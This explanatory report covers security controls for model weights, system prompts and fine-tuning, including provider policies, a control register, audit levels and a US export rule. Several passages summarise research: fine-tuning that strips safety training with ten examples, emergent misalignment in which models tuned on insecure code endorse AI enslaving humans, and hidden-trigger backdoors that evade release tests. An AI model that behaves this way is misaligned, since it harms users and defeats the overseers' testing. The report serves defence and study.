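Amazon's cloud business, AWS, has offered fine-tuning of one Claude model, Claude 3 Haiku, through its AI service, Bedrock. AWS's *Fine-tuning for Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku in Amazon Bedrock* (2024) advertised Bedrock as the only fully managed service for fine-tuning Claude. AWS's *Customize a model with fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock* still listed the model in July 2026, in the Oregon region only. But AWS's *Model lifecycle (Legacy)* shows that the model reached the end of its life there on 10 September, so customers seem no longer able to fine-tune Claude this way. AWS also refuses new fine-tuning runs on models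 it has marked as "Legacy". Since 30 September this has ruled out the last of Meta's Llama models on the July list, which leaves Amazon's own models.

Google is the most open of these companies, but it too withholds fine-tuning for its best model. Google Cloud announced in its *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* on 20 November 2026 that fine-tuning for Gemini 3.8 Flash was generally available. Google had announced its frontier model, Gemini 4 Carbon, ten days earlier, and that announcement does not mention fine-tuning.

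Any of these companies may make private arrangements with large customers. OpenAI's timeline gives no reason for the closure, so we can't assume it was a security measure, although the closure reduces the number of people who can alter OpenAI's models. Open-weight models are becoming easier to tune. AWS's *Amazon SageMaker AI now supports serverless reinforcement fine-tuning for 12 additional models* (2026) describes a service that lets customers tune models without managing any machines. A company that hosts open models can refuse a suspicious dataset, but the customer can download the same weights and train them elsewhere.

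### Five permissions instead of one

Many companies treat fine-tuning as one permission that an account either has or lacks. It is safer to divide it into five. At the bank, the division might look like this:

| Permission | Who should hold it | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the base model | Model owner | Exact versions on an approved list |
| Supply the data | Data team | Datasets that a second person has reviewed |
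| Start the run | Machine-learning engineer | Approved pairs of model and dataset |
| Download or copy the result | Nobody by default, apart from the backup program | Two approvals for each further copy |
| Put the result into service | Release manager | Versions that have passed the release test |

The person who chooses the base model for a fine-tuning run should not also be able to release the resulting model. OpenAI and Microsoft both let customers fine-tune a model they have already fine-tuned, so an employee could choose an old experimental version that steers users towards a friend's brokerage firm. If his colleagues supply good data and the engineer starts the run correctly, the log will look normal. If he can also release the result, nobody else has a reason to check which base he used. A separate release manager would compare the base with the approved list and block the release.

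A company with only two people on the team can have one do everything through the end of training and the other approve and release the fine-tuned model.

Microsoft's standard roles partly separate training a model from deploying it. Foundry Users may train models but only Owners may deploy them, and an Owner can do both alone. A customer can also create a role that combines the two permissions, or turn on automatic deployment, which puts a model on a live endpoint (an address that receives requests) as soon as training succeeds.

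Google Cloud's *Use checkpoints in Gemini model tuning* explains that its service deploys checkpoints, saved intermediate versions of the model, to new endpoints while training is still under way. Whoever starts a run therefore also creates models that can answer requests. The bank has to guard the setting in its own application that determines which endpoint customers reach, because changing that setting is what puts a model into service.

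Copying matters even if the provider never hands over the weights. Microsoft lets customers copy checkpoints between subscriptions, so an employee who isn't allowed to release a model in the bank's main subscription could copy it to a test subscription where every developer is an Owner. OpenAI's *Fine Tuning*, a reference for programmers, includes commands to create and delete permissions on a checkpoint.

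### Checks before training starts

A provider first needs to know whose data it is training on. It can verify a company's identity and intended use before granting access, and require a strong login for each run. Removing unused accounts also helps, because their owners may not notice an intruder. OpenAI effectively did this on 2 July 2026, when it stopped accepting fine-tuning runs from organisations that had not used a fine-tuned model in the past 60 days.

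Verification identifies the company but not the person using its account. Someone with a stolen access key benefits from the company's good reputation, and an honest customer can still damage its own model by accident. When a customer buys through a reseller, the provider may know only the reseller. In November 2026 Google introduced labels that let a reseller tag requests for text and video with an anonymous identifier for each user. The announcement does not mention fine-tuning runs, so a reseller should keep its own record of who supplied each dataset.

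The next check is on the data. Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)*, which dates from the GPT-4o generation, describes an automatic check for violence, sexual content, hate and self-harm. If the check finds harmful content above a set severity, the run fails and the customer learns which categories caused the failure. Customers can't change the thresholds, so an intruder using a customer's account can't relax them.

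Such filters also reject acceptable data. In the OpenAI developer forum thread *Fine-tuning blocked*, a user complained that the service had refused a clean file as unsafe without explaining why. In another thread, *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a user reported failing a safety test with a dataset that had passed earlier, and a reply said that OpenAI had since changed the system. Neither claim is verified, but a company that depends on fine-tuning should allow time for an unexpected refusal.

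A more serious limitation is that fine-tuning can weaken a model's safeguards even when each training example looks harmless, according to a policy brief from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI). The filter also checks only for certain categories of content, such as violence and hate, so a file full of outdated mortgage fees would pass.

The customer therefore has to examine the data itself, and a small sample is not enough. Suppose 50 of the bank's 5,000 examples are faulty. A reviewer who reads 100 at random has about a 36% chance of seeing none of them. Reading 300 reduces that to about 5%. If only 10 examples are faulty, a reviewer who reads 300 still misses them all more than half the time. Against a small number of planted examples, knowing where every example came from and who could edit the file is more useful than sampling.

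Tenant isolation keeps each customer's data, adapters and answers separate from other customers'. The host can give each customer separate storage and encryption keys, and check on every request that the adapter belongs to the account requesting it. Microsoft runs its safety checks in a private workspace for each customer. It also states that it does not train shared models on customers' data or pass the data to the models' developers. AWS's *Customize a model with reinforcement fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock* states that training data stays inside AWS's environment.

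Customers have to take much of this on trust. Zhou and colleagues assessed 50 defences for hosted models and found that customers could not by themselves adopt any of the cryptographic or hardware protections against the provider. Customers who share chips may also learn something about each other's prompts from response times. Isolation doesn't guarantee that data stays in one region either. Microsoft's cheaper "Global" training copies data and weights to whichever region runs the training, so a bank that must keep data in one region has to choose the "Standard" option. Isolation also doesn't stop an intruder from uploading bad data through the customer's own account.

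The provider can also limit the settings of a fine-tuning run. Microsoft lets customers adjust how many examples the model sees per update, how strongly each update changes the weights and how many times training goes through the dataset. Google Cloud restricts the size of the adapter and the dataset, and its default quota may allow a project only one run at a time. These limits prevent some failed runs and slow down an intruder who is spending the customer's money.

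Minimum dataset sizes offer little protection against a harmful change. OpenAI and Microsoft accept datasets with as few as ten examples. Microsoft's documentation describes that number as too small to influence the answers noticeably, but Qi and colleagues removed the safety training of GPT-3.5 Turbo with no more than ten. A higher minimum would not help much, because an attacker could reach it by adding ordinary examples.

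### When a narrow task changes the whole model

A company can also make a model harmful by accident. The best-known evidence is *Emergent Misalignment* (2025) by Betley, Tan and colleagues. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asked for help with a program and the assistant supplied code with a security flaw without mentioning it. Then they asked the tuned model unrelated questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world.

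The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time on eight questions that the researchers had selected. These answers included recommendations of dangerous or illegal acts and claims that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers. On a broader set of questions that the researchers had fixed in advance, the fine-tuned model's rate was about 6%, which is probably a better guide to ordinary use.

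One comparison model in the experiment was trained on secure code and behaved normally. Another was trained on flawed code that the users in its examples had requested for teaching a security class, and it also gave almost no misaligned answers. The flawed code alone was therefore not enough to cause the problem, and the misaligned model seems to have generalised from the assistant's apparent willingness to harm an unsuspecting user.

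The effect was weaker in some other models, including one from Alibaba's Qwen family. A later version of the work, *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (*Nature*, January 2026), reported misaligned answers in as many as 50% of cases. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) produced the effect by fine-tuning models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and encouragement of dangerous sports. Up to 40% of those models' answers were misaligned, and the effect appeared even in a model with half a billion parameters.

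In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang and colleagues at OpenAI identified patterns in a model's internal calculations that resembled a villainous character and became stronger after such training, which may explain the change in behaviour. Further training on a few hundred good examples largely restored normal behaviour, but a company has to notice the problem before it can use this remedy.

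The researchers deliberately filled the datasets in these experiments with bad examples. A bank's real conversations would mix some poor advice with plenty of sound advice, so the bank should not expect a rate of 20%. But bad advice about loans would still pass a filter for violence and hate, and a test with only mortgage questions might not reveal that the model had also begun to answer other questions maliciously.

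### Comparing the tuned model with the base model

A base model's safety results don't carry over to its tuned versions. Microsoft (2026) warned that safety training can be more fragile than teams assume once someone adapts a model. OpenAI tests each tuned model in 13 categories, including hate, self-harm and illegal acts, and blocks it if too many answers in any category fail. Microsoft's older documentation describes testing with simulated conversations in the same four categories as its data check. OpenAI still tells customers to run their own tests, which makes sense because no provider knows what an assistant for mortgage customers must never do.

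Suppose the bank puts together 500 unsafe requests, some about money and many about other subjects, and sends them to both models with the same system prompt. The base model complies with 10 and the tuned model with 25.

| | Base model | Tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe requests | 500 | 500 |
| Complied | 10 | 25 |
| Rate | 2% | 5% |

To find out whether this could be chance, the bank first assumes that both models have the same true rate. The best estimate of that rate is 35 out of 1,000, or 3.5%. The difference between two samples of 500 would then typically vary by about

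√(0.035 × 0.965 × (1/500 + 1/500)) ≈ 0.0116,

or 1.16 percentage points. The observed difference is 3 points, so z, the difference divided by its typical variation, is 3 / 1.16, or about 2.6. If the models were equally safe, a difference at least this large in either direction would occur about once in 100 tests. The bank should hold the tuned model back and look at the 25 answers.

The formula treats the two sets of results as independent, although both models received the same requests. A more exact method, McNemar's test, counts only the requests on which the models differed. If all 10 of the base model's failures were also among the tuned model's 25, there would be 15 new failures and no improvements, and z would rise to about 3.9. If none of the failures overlapped, z would be about 2.5, so the conclusion is the same either way.

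A smaller test could have missed the change. With 100 requests, the same rates of 2% and 5% give a z of only about 1.2, a difference that could easily be due to chance. That doesn't show the models are equally safe, so "no significant difference" is a bad rule for approving a release. The bank should decide beforehand how large an increase it would accept and use enough requests to detect one.

If the tuned model complied with none of the 500 requests, its true compliance rate could still be above zero. The 95% upper bound is the rate, p, at which the model would still have a 5% chance of complying with none of them. Solving (1 − p)^500 = 0.05 gives about 0.6%, or about 600 of every 100,000 unsafe requests. To reduce the bound to 0.1%, the bank would need about 3,000 requests without a single failure.

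The bound holds only for requests like those in the test. If all 500 were polite and in English, the bank learns little about how the model answers angry customers who write in Polish. The bound also depends on reliable grading, so if a program decides which answers count as compliance, staff should check the failures and a sample of the passes by hand, without knowing which model wrote them. The bank should add harmless requests, because a model that refuses everything would otherwise pass.

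Like the tests of a downloaded model, this test cannot rule out a hidden trigger. Betley and colleagues trained one version of their model to write flawed code only when a certain phrase appeared in the request. Misaligned answers were common when the phrase was present, but occurred less than 0.1% of the time without it. A test of 500 ordinary requests would more often than not find no failures in such a model, and the bank would then calculate a reassuring upper bound of 0.6% on the failure rate. The bank therefore has to rely more on controlling who can supply data and choose the base model.

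### Approving, recording and withdrawing a model

An approval should name one exact checkpoint, because someone could otherwise test the final checkpoint and then release an earlier one, by mistake or on purpose. OpenAI and Microsoft keep the three most recent checkpoints of a run, and Google may keep about ten. The approval should also cover the system prompt, since Microsoft warns that a tuned model may not perform as expected with a different prompt from the one used in training.

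Microsoft's general advice on testing AI systems is to treat the result as a go or no-go decision. The release manager needs the authority to block a release, even if the product team has announced a launch date. But even a careful release manager can judge only the evidence, so they would approve a model with a well-hidden trigger.

For each run, the log should record who chose the base model, who supplied the data and who started the training, along with the settings, the checkpoint, the test results and the approver. These entries also provide the model's lineage record. Microsoft lets customers fix the seed, the number that determines the random choices in training, so an investigator can usually repeat a run and get the same result.

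The bank should keep its own copy of the dataset and its hash. Microsoft's safety check stores only the result, and customers can delete the files they uploaded, so an intruder with the right access could delete the evidence. A log in the provider's service also won't show training done elsewhere, such as on an open model downloaded to a private computer.

To withdraw a model, the bank first has to switch its application back to an approved version, then revoke the access of whoever caused the problem. In Microsoft's service, deleting a deployment leaves the underlying model in place, so anyone with the right role can deploy it again. The bank also has to find copies in other subscriptions and later models trained from the bad one, but it can't recall a copy that an employee has downloaded.

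The fallback version may not be available when the bank needs it. Microsoft deletes the deployment of a customised model after more than 15 days without use. The model itself remains, but an engineer would have to redeploy it during an incident. On AWS, customers may lose access to a Legacy model after 15 days of inactivity. A company can avoid both problems by sending the fallback model a few test questions every week.

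Providers also withdraw models on their own schedule. If the bank's adapter is based on OpenAI's GPT-4.1, the assistant needs a replacement model by 14 January 2027. OpenAI recommends GPT-6 Luna, but the bank cannot fine-tune it through the self-service platform. The bank must either move what the adapter learned into the prompt or tune an open model, and then run the release test again.

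## Putting a control set together and testing it

Safeguards for weights, prompts and fine-tuning often depend on each other, so a company needs one register that lists which copies each control covers, who is responsible for it and how to test it. A fictional example can illustrate how a company might build such a register and have it checked.

### The company, its assets and its attackers

Suppose a company with 60 employees sells an assistant that helps insurers assess claims. The company runs a 56-gigabyte open-weight model on rented servers and writes the system prompt itself. For each of its 30 insurers, it trains an adapter on that insurer's old claim letters. The assistant recommends whether to pay a claim, and an employee of the insurer decides.

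| Asset | Where the copies are | Main concern |
|---|---|---|
| Base weights | Serving machines, evaluation machine, backups | Someone alters the file |
| 30 adapters of 200 megabytes each | The same places, plus the adapter store | Theft exposes claimants' data; tampering changes recommendations |
| Claim letters for training | Training machine, labelling contractor, backups | Theft or planted examples |
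| System prompt | Prompt store, serving machines | An unauthorised edit |
| Fine-tuning access | Accounts of six engineers | The wrong person starts a run |
| Signing and decryption keys | Key management service | A thief with the keys can get past other controls |

The company plans for two attackers. One is a criminal who has bought an employee's password and wants the claim letters. The other is an engineer who works with a dishonest repair shop and wants the assistant to recommend paying the shop's invoices.

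The company does not plan for attacks by a foreign intelligence service. A state that wanted the base model could download it, and a company of this size could hardly afford to stop a state that wanted the letters. The managing director signs this decision, and the company shows it to the insurers, who can ask for stronger protection if they disagree.

### Why "access is restricted" cannot be tested

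Many security policies contain a sentence such as "access to model files is restricted". An assessor could hardly ever fail a company on it, because it would be true even if all 60 employees could copy every adapter, as long as the public could not. The sentence leaves out which files it covers, who may open them, and whether those people may also copy or overwrite them.

The claims company replaces it with this rule:

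> Only the three engineers on the access list may copy an adapter, and another engineer on the list must approve each copy. The store blocks attempts by anyone else and alerts the security lead within 15 minutes. The security lead reviews the list every three months and removes people from it within 24 hours of their leaving the team.

The assessor can test whether each part of this rule holds. She can look for a fourth name in the store's permissions, try to copy a dummy adapter without approval, and time the alert. She can also compare the date an engineer left with the date he lost access.

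No standard sets the limit at three. The company chose three so that two engineers are available when the third is on holiday, and another company might justify five. An assessor can check whether the company keeps to its own limit, but whether that limit is low enough is a matter of judgement.

An organisation can set such values in advance. For example, the US Department of Education's *Information Technology (IT) System and Communications Protection (SC) Standard* (2025) combines the controls in NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (SP 800-53) with the department's own values.

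An organisation may need to add its own rules to a control even after filling in the blanks. *SC-7(10) Prevent Exfiltration*, myctrl.tools' copy of one catalogue entry, requires an organisation to prevent exfiltration and run exfiltration tests at a frequency it chooses. The frequency is the only blank, so a company that fills in "once a year" still has to add its own rule on how much data may leave.

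### A register of 14 controls

The control numbers and names below come from the catalogue. The claims company set the values itself because NIST has not finished its overlays for AI. The first five controls determine who may use or change the assets.

| Control | Asset | Requirement with values | Evidence | Test | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AC-3, access enforcement | Adapters | The server loads an insurer's adapter only for that insurer's account | Server rules; log of refusals | Request one insurer's adapter from another's test account | An answer instead of a refusal |
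| AC-6, least privilege | Base weights, adapters | The serving program may only read; the training program may add adapters but not overwrite them; three engineers may copy them; review every three months | Exported permissions; dated reviews | Try to overwrite a dummy adapter from the serving account | The write succeeds |
| CM-3, configuration change control | Fine-tuning runs | A run starts only after someone who did not prepare the dataset has approved it and the base version | Approval records | Start a run without approval; match past runs with approvals | A run with no approval or a later one |
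| CM-4, impact analyses | New adapters | 1,500 unsafe requests before release; no release if unsafe answers rise by more than 2 percentage points | Results that name the adapter's hash | Repeat the test on two live adapters | No results, or results for another file |
| CM-5, access restrictions for change | System prompt, live adapters, signing key | Only the release program may sign files or write to production, after two approvals; one engineer may restore the last approved version | Release settings; list of administrators | The administrator with the most rights tries to release a harmless change alone | The change goes live |

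CM-3 and CM-5 are easy to confuse. CM-3 covers how the company decides on a change, and CM-5 covers who is technically able to make one. A company with a careful approval procedure can still fail CM-5 if an administrator can edit the live prompt directly.

CM-4 also applies to small changes. In its January outline, NIST warned that minor configuration changes could significantly alter how a predictive model behaves. The claims company therefore runs a shorter version of the test whenever it changes the prompt, the chat template or the program that loads the model.

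The next four controls establish what the company is running and where it came from.

| Control | Asset | Requirement with values | Evidence | Test | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CM-8, system component inventory | All copies of weights, adapters, prompts and letters | Engineers register a new copy within one working day; a program searches all storage every week | Register; last four search reports | Put a dummy adapter on the evaluation machine | The next search misses it |
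| SR-4, provenance | Adapters | One record per adapter, with the base version, dataset hash, settings and person who started the run | The records | Trace a live adapter back to its letters | A step that nobody can document |
| SR-11, component authenticity | Downloaded base weights | Accept only a pinned version with the publisher's signature; the security lead signs any exception | Intake records | Submit a dummy model with a valid signature from the wrong signer | The intake program accepts it |
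| SI-7, software, firmware and information integrity | Base weights, adapters, prompt | Compare hashes at every load and every night in storage; refuse any mismatch | Load log; server settings | Change one byte in a copy on a test server | The server loads it |

The last five controls protect secrets and help the company notice when something has gone wrong.

| Control | Asset | Requirement with values | Evidence | Test | Sign of failure |
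|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SC-28, protection of information at rest | Adapters, letters, all backups | 256-bit encryption with a separate key for each insurer | Key list; storage settings | Restore a backup on a machine without the keys | A readable file |
| SC-7(10), prevent exfiltration | Adapters, letters | The adapter store cannot reach the internet; serving machines may only answer requests; monthly tests, and one after each network change | Firewall rules; test reports | Try to send out a 200-megabyte dummy adapter | It arrives, or no alert follows within 15 minutes |
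| AU-2, event logging | Adapters, fine-tuning access, prompt | Record every copy, training run and release; keep entries for 12 months where engineers cannot delete them | Log settings | Copy a dummy adapter in each environment | A copy without an entry |
| AU-6, audit record review, analysis and reporting | The same logs | The engineer on duty handles alerts within an hour; the security lead reads the list of copies and runs every Monday | Review notes with decisions | Two authorised testers copy a dummy adapter at 2 a.m. | Nobody asks them why |
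| SA-9, external system services | Letters at the labelling contractor | The contractor deletes each batch within 30 days; the company checks twice a year | Contract; deletion records | Look for a marked dummy letter after day 30 | The letter is still there |

For SC-7(10), the company restricts connections because no workable cap on outgoing data would protect files this small. Its answers to insurers already total about 200 megabytes a day (about 100,000 answers of about 2 kilobytes each), which is the size of one adapter. An intruder who controlled the serving program could still get around the restriction by hiding pieces of an adapter in answers to his own requests. The company would then depend on someone noticing that one account was receiving far more data than usual.

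### What other companies would change

A developer of unreleased frontier weights would prioritize keeping the base weights secret and would probably have to plan for attacks by states. SC-28 and SC-7(10) would then cover the base weights wherever they are, including during training.

The developer could also cap outgoing data at 1 gigabyte a day. Stealing even a tenth of a 2-terabyte model would then take 200 days, and a security lead who read the traffic report every Monday would have 28 chances to notice.

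The developer made the weights itself, so SR-11 would mainly apply to its chips and servers, which an attacker could tamper with before delivery. The developer would also need controls for staff screening and for entry to the building. The claims company rents its servers and leaves building security to their owner.

A firm that only calls someone else's model has no weights to encrypt or check against a hash. It would still need CM-5 and SI-7 for its system prompt, AC-6 for the key to its account, and AU-6 to notice unusual use. Because it cannot inspect the model directly, under CM-4 it would ask the model a fixed set of questions every week and whenever the provider announced a new version.

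Barrett, Newman and colleagues (2025), in *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models*, offer a way to divide the remaining work. They recommend that an organisation take responsibility for a risk if it has or could develop the information and capability to act, or if it is much better placed than others in the supply chain. Under that rule, the provider has to protect the weights, and the firm has to protect its own prompt and decide which actions the model's answers may trigger.

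SA-9 becomes the firm's main control over the weights. A small customer can rarely inspect a large provider, so it usually has to rely on an existing audit report. It should check the report's scope first, since an audit of the provider's billing system and offices would not cover who can copy the model.

### How an assessor checks the register

The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026), which accompany the AI Controls Matrix, describe how to check each control. To check secure development, for example, an auditor interviews the people in charge, reads the policy, obtains a complete list of models and examines a sample of them.

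Before taking the sample, the auditor compares the register with training logs and deployment records. Suppose the claims company's register contains 61 adapters trained in the past year, but the training log contains 64 runs. The auditor would never find the three missing adapters by sampling the register, and those are the ones most likely to have skipped approval.

Some of the guidelines can be tested as written. One instruction on model integrity is to "confirm that integrity verification occurs after any model transfer or change of hands". An auditor can take five recent transfers and check whether a hash comparison followed each one. Another instruction requires "strong" cryptographic algorithms, which leaves the auditor to decide what counts as strong. A company can settle this beforehand by naming SHA-256 in its register.

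The guidelines require hash comparisons at least once a year and after a model changes hands, far less often than the claims company's nightly check. A companion control requires signature verification whenever someone loads a model from storage. The Cloud Security Alliance tells auditors to confirm that the company records access to weights and training data. It treats a missing record of a fine-tuning run as an anomaly, so an assessor who finds a gap in the training log should report it even if nothing else looks wrong.

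Documents show only what the company intends, so the assessor also has to check the actual settings. She doesn't need to sample them, because a program can compare all 60 employee accounts with the access list in seconds. That leaves her more time for records that a person has to read, such as dataset approvals.

To check logging, the guidelines have assessors do almost nothing but interview people and inspect records. The register's tests go further because the assessor attempts what the control should prevent. She needs written permission and a dummy file that would be harmless if leaked, and one manager has to know about the test so that he can stop it. The people who review the alerts should not know, or the test will show only how they behave when they expect one.

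In a penetration test, the tester gets a goal and looks for any route to it. The claims company could ask an outside team to obtain a dummy adapter or change one word of the live prompt, starting with an ordinary employee's password. Testing only the public website would miss much of the danger. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warn in *Frontier AI Auditing* that a company can protect its public interface well and leave its weight storage comparatively exposed. A failed attack is weaker evidence of security than a successful one is of a flaw, since another team with more time might have found a way in.

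### Forgotten copies, empty approvals and unread logs

An assessor may find that a control works on the main copy and nowhere else. She can detect this by checking the same few controls in every place on the asset list:

| Check | Production | Backups | Evaluation machine | Labelling contractor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption | Yes | Yes, but with one key for all insurers | No | No evidence |
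| Named accounts | Yes | Yes | One shared account | No evidence |
| Hash comparison | Yes | No | No | No evidence |
| Log of copies | Yes | Yes | No | No evidence |

An intruder would go to the evaluation machine, which holds the same adapters as production but has almost none of the protection. Engineers often set up such a machine for a week of experiments and keep using it for a year. Until the contractor supplies evidence, the assessor should treat "no evidence" as a failure, because the company can't show that the letters are safe there.

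An auditor can make the same mistake by examining only a developer's best-known product, which Brundage and colleagues call "portfolio blindness". Frontier developers also keep many checkpoints, internal research models and versions for particular customers, and some place weights in a data centre that a customer controls. The auditor's conclusion can be correct about the product and still mislead readers about the company.

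People may also approve changes without checking them. Suppose the claims company's records show 240 approved changes in a year, no rejections, and a typical interval of 20 seconds between request and approval. That is suspicious, although small changes may need little time and engineers may submit only good ones. The assessor can get better evidence by requesting a training run that uses the wrong insurer's letters and seeing whether the approver notices. If he approves it, she stops the run before it starts. The company could then require approvers to write one sentence about what they checked, or stop requiring approval for trivial changes so that approvers have time for the rest.

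Logs go unread for similar reasons. If the monitoring program raises 400 alerts a day and each takes three minutes to examine, examining them all takes 20 hours, which is more than one engineer can do in a day. He will probably close most alerts unread, and the log will still show that someone dealt with them. The assessor should ask for cases in which a review led to action, such as a revoked account. She should also switch off the log feed from one test machine to see whether anyone notices, because when logs stop arriving, the monitoring system looks the same as when there is nothing to report.

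### Scores from 0 to 3

Many companies summarise their controls with maturity scores. Huang, Halak and Kang (2026), in *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework*, defined four levels for each of 62 properties of an AI system. Four of them bear directly on model-layer assets:

| Property | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight encryption | None | Occasional | In storage only | From end to end, with keys in dedicated hardware |
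| Published hashes | None | Hashes only | Signed hashes | Signed, with provenance in a registry |
| Fine-tuning audit | None | Occasional | A set workflow | Enforced and audited |
| Audit trail | None | Fragmented | Centralised | Unchangeable, kept for at least a year |

Descriptions like these are better than asking a manager to rate encryption as "good" or "very good", but a company could still score 3 for an unchangeable audit trail even if nobody reads it.

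A bigger problem is that an average can hide a missing control. If the claims company scores 3 on 13 of its 14 controls and 0 on encryption, its average is about 2.8. A board would probably be pleased with that number, even though anyone who stole a backup could read every adapter on it. An average also treats every step between levels as equal, but the levels are only a ranking. Going from no encryption to some may reduce the risk far more than going from 2 to 3.

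Huang and colleagues avoid averages when they rate the defences against an attack. They divide the relevant controls into mandatory ones, which nothing can replace, and compensating ones, which can stand in for each other:

strength = min(lowest mandatory score, highest compensating score)

Suppose the company rates its protection against the theft of an adapter. Access control (scored 3) and encryption (0) are mandatory, while blocked connections (2) and log review (3) are compensating. The strength is min(0, 3) = 0, although the four scores average 2. If the company raises encryption to 2, the strength rises to 2, while the average rises only to 2.5.

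The researchers applied their method to five open-source AI projects, then recalculated the results as if each project had strengthened up to eight controls to level 3. The summed risk index fell by 7% to 18%. In every project, however, at least one attack kept the highest possible risk rating because a control essential to stopping it was still missing. A manager who saw only the total would have reported progress, possibly without knowing that these attacks remained.

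The result depends on which controls count as mandatory. When the researchers made all of them mandatory, every project received the worst possible total, both before and after the improvements. A company should therefore make a control mandatory only if its absence would allow an attack. The researchers also proved that improving a control never raises a system's risk rating under their rules, but this does not show that anyone chose the right mandatory controls.

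The scores are also uncertain. A second assessor rescored two of the projects and gave the same score in 60% of cases and a score within one level in 96.7%. The researchers thought these differences were unlikely to change the overall results much. At the bottom of the scale, however, a one-level difference can determine whether a mandatory control counts as missing. For published hashes, one assessor gave both projects a 1 and the other gave both a 0. Most disagreements arose where documents described a practice but no file proved it, and the researchers kept the lower score in unclear cases. A company can also use the lower score when evidence is unclear, then report its lowest mandatory score to the board with the name of the control.

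### What an outside audit can establish

Insurers may not want to rely on the claims company's own tests, just as governments may not want to rely on frontier developers' own tests. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence an audit of a frontier developer justifies. The costs are their rough estimates.

| Level | Duration and cost | Access | What auditors can detect | What they can miss |
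|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Queries to several versions of a system; some internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps in documents | Differences between documents and practice |
| AAL-2 | Months; $1 million or more | Some model internals, samples of training logs, incident records, staff interviews | Careless practice; basic security failures | Problems in systems they did not sample; hidden training runs |
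| AAL-3 | Several years; several million dollars a year | All models, records and decisions, with continuous monitoring | Most concealment; large undisclosed runs | Compromised monitoring or hardware |
| AAL-4 | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Hardware checks, unannounced inspections, several independent teams | Deliberate deception, including small hidden runs | Entirely new methods of evasion |

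The step from AAL-1 to AAL-2 matters most for checking whether weights are safe, because auditors at AAL-1 largely accept what the company tells them and could miss an unencrypted backup. The paper recommends AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. In January 2026 the researchers expected AAL-2 to become practical by the middle of the year, AAL-3 possibly in early 2027 and AAL-4 possibly in late 2027. The AAL-3 and AAL-4 dates depended on large investments beginning soon.

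Giving auditors deeper access makes an audit more reliable, but it also adds people who could leak something. The paper suggests that auditors work on the company's premises, use monitored devices or run their tests in a protected environment. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried a protected environment in which neither side could see the other's secrets, but only with small systems that were not in production. The developer should also add the auditors to its register and give them named accounts that expire when the audit ends.

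An audit can become outdated within days if the company changes its prompt or replaces an adapter. Brundage and colleagues would therefore attach conditions to each conclusion, such as the model version and safety settings, and suspend the conclusion if one of them changes significantly. They would review slow-moving matters such as governance once or twice a year, look at new releases and incidents as they happen, and monitor settings continuously. At AAL-2, auditors would also compare statistical patterns in the answers of the audited and live models to confirm that the two models are the same.

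The claims company doesn't need a million-dollar audit, but its report to insurers could, like such an audit, state the conditions under which it holds. It could list the base version, the hashes of the prompt and adapters, and the date of the last exfiltration test. An insurer that later received a different hash for its adapter would know that the report no longer covered it.

Auditors also need to be independent. The paper recommends that lead auditors own no shares in the company and that their pay not depend on the result. Even then, an auditor whom the company chooses and pays may be reluctant to risk losing the client, so the paper also calls for other ways of paying for audits. This will matter more once Illinois requires audits in 2028.

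The paper also acknowledges that auditors have no generally accepted criteria for frontier AI that are detailed enough to apply. Two competent auditors could therefore examine the same developer and disagree about whether it passes. A register like the claims company's narrows the disagreement, because both auditors can check whether more than three engineers can copy an adapter, although they could still disagree about whether three is too many.

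## Why the law names so few controls, and whether it should name more

Auditors would disagree less often if the law listed the controls to check. Most laws on AI security don't, but the United States published such a list in January 2025 for companies that wanted to store the weights of powerful models abroad. The government never enforced the list and has since repealed it. It still shows how specific a regulator can be, so it is a good test of the usual explanations for why other laws are vague.

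### The export rule of January 2025

BIS, the US Commerce Department's export-control office, published the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion on 15 January 2025. The rule mainly restricted sales of advanced chips, but it also introduced licences for exporting certain model weights, which the law firm Faegre Drinker's summary, *US Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule*, describes as the closed (unpublished) weights of models trained with more than 10^26 operations.

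The rule made an exception for companies headquartered in listed partner countries. According to the unofficial copy in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), these companies could hold such weights in most of the world without a licence if the facility met three paragraphs of security requirements. Data centres that wanted a standing authorisation to receive American chips had to meet the same requirements.

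| Subject | Main requirements |
|---|---|
| General security | NIST's SP 800-53 at the level of FedRAMP High, plus nine named controls, including role-based access, penetration tests of the building and continuous guards |
| Importance of the weights | A "high" rating for confidentiality, integrity and availability |
| Proof | A yearly attestation by an assessor that FedRAMP has accredited |
| AI in particular | Every best practice in an information sheet from the NSA, an American intelligence agency; logs of use, including fine-tuning |
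| Storage of weights | Devices that no other organisation uses |
| Interfaces to the weights | Monitored limits on output, set no higher than the interface needs |
| Building | No windows around the servers; patrols, or intrusion detection with a 15-minute response |
| Staff | Vetting of everyone with unescorted access; a programme against insider threats |

The EU's Code of Practice leaves open how to limit an interface's output when no single figure suits every model. BIS solved this in its clause on interfaces by basing the limit on time. If an interface's permitted rate would let someone extract the weights within six months, the interface had to be a narrow one, such as a service that only answers prompts or accepts fine-tuning jobs. For a 2-terabyte model, the threshold is about 127 kilobytes per second. If a thief could compress the weights to a quarter of their size, it would fall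 to about 32 kilobytes per second, but the rule did not specify which size to use.

The list did not mention system prompts. It required companies to log fine-tuning but set no rule on who could start a run. It applied only as a condition for storing weights abroad, so a developer that kept its weights at home did not have to follow it.

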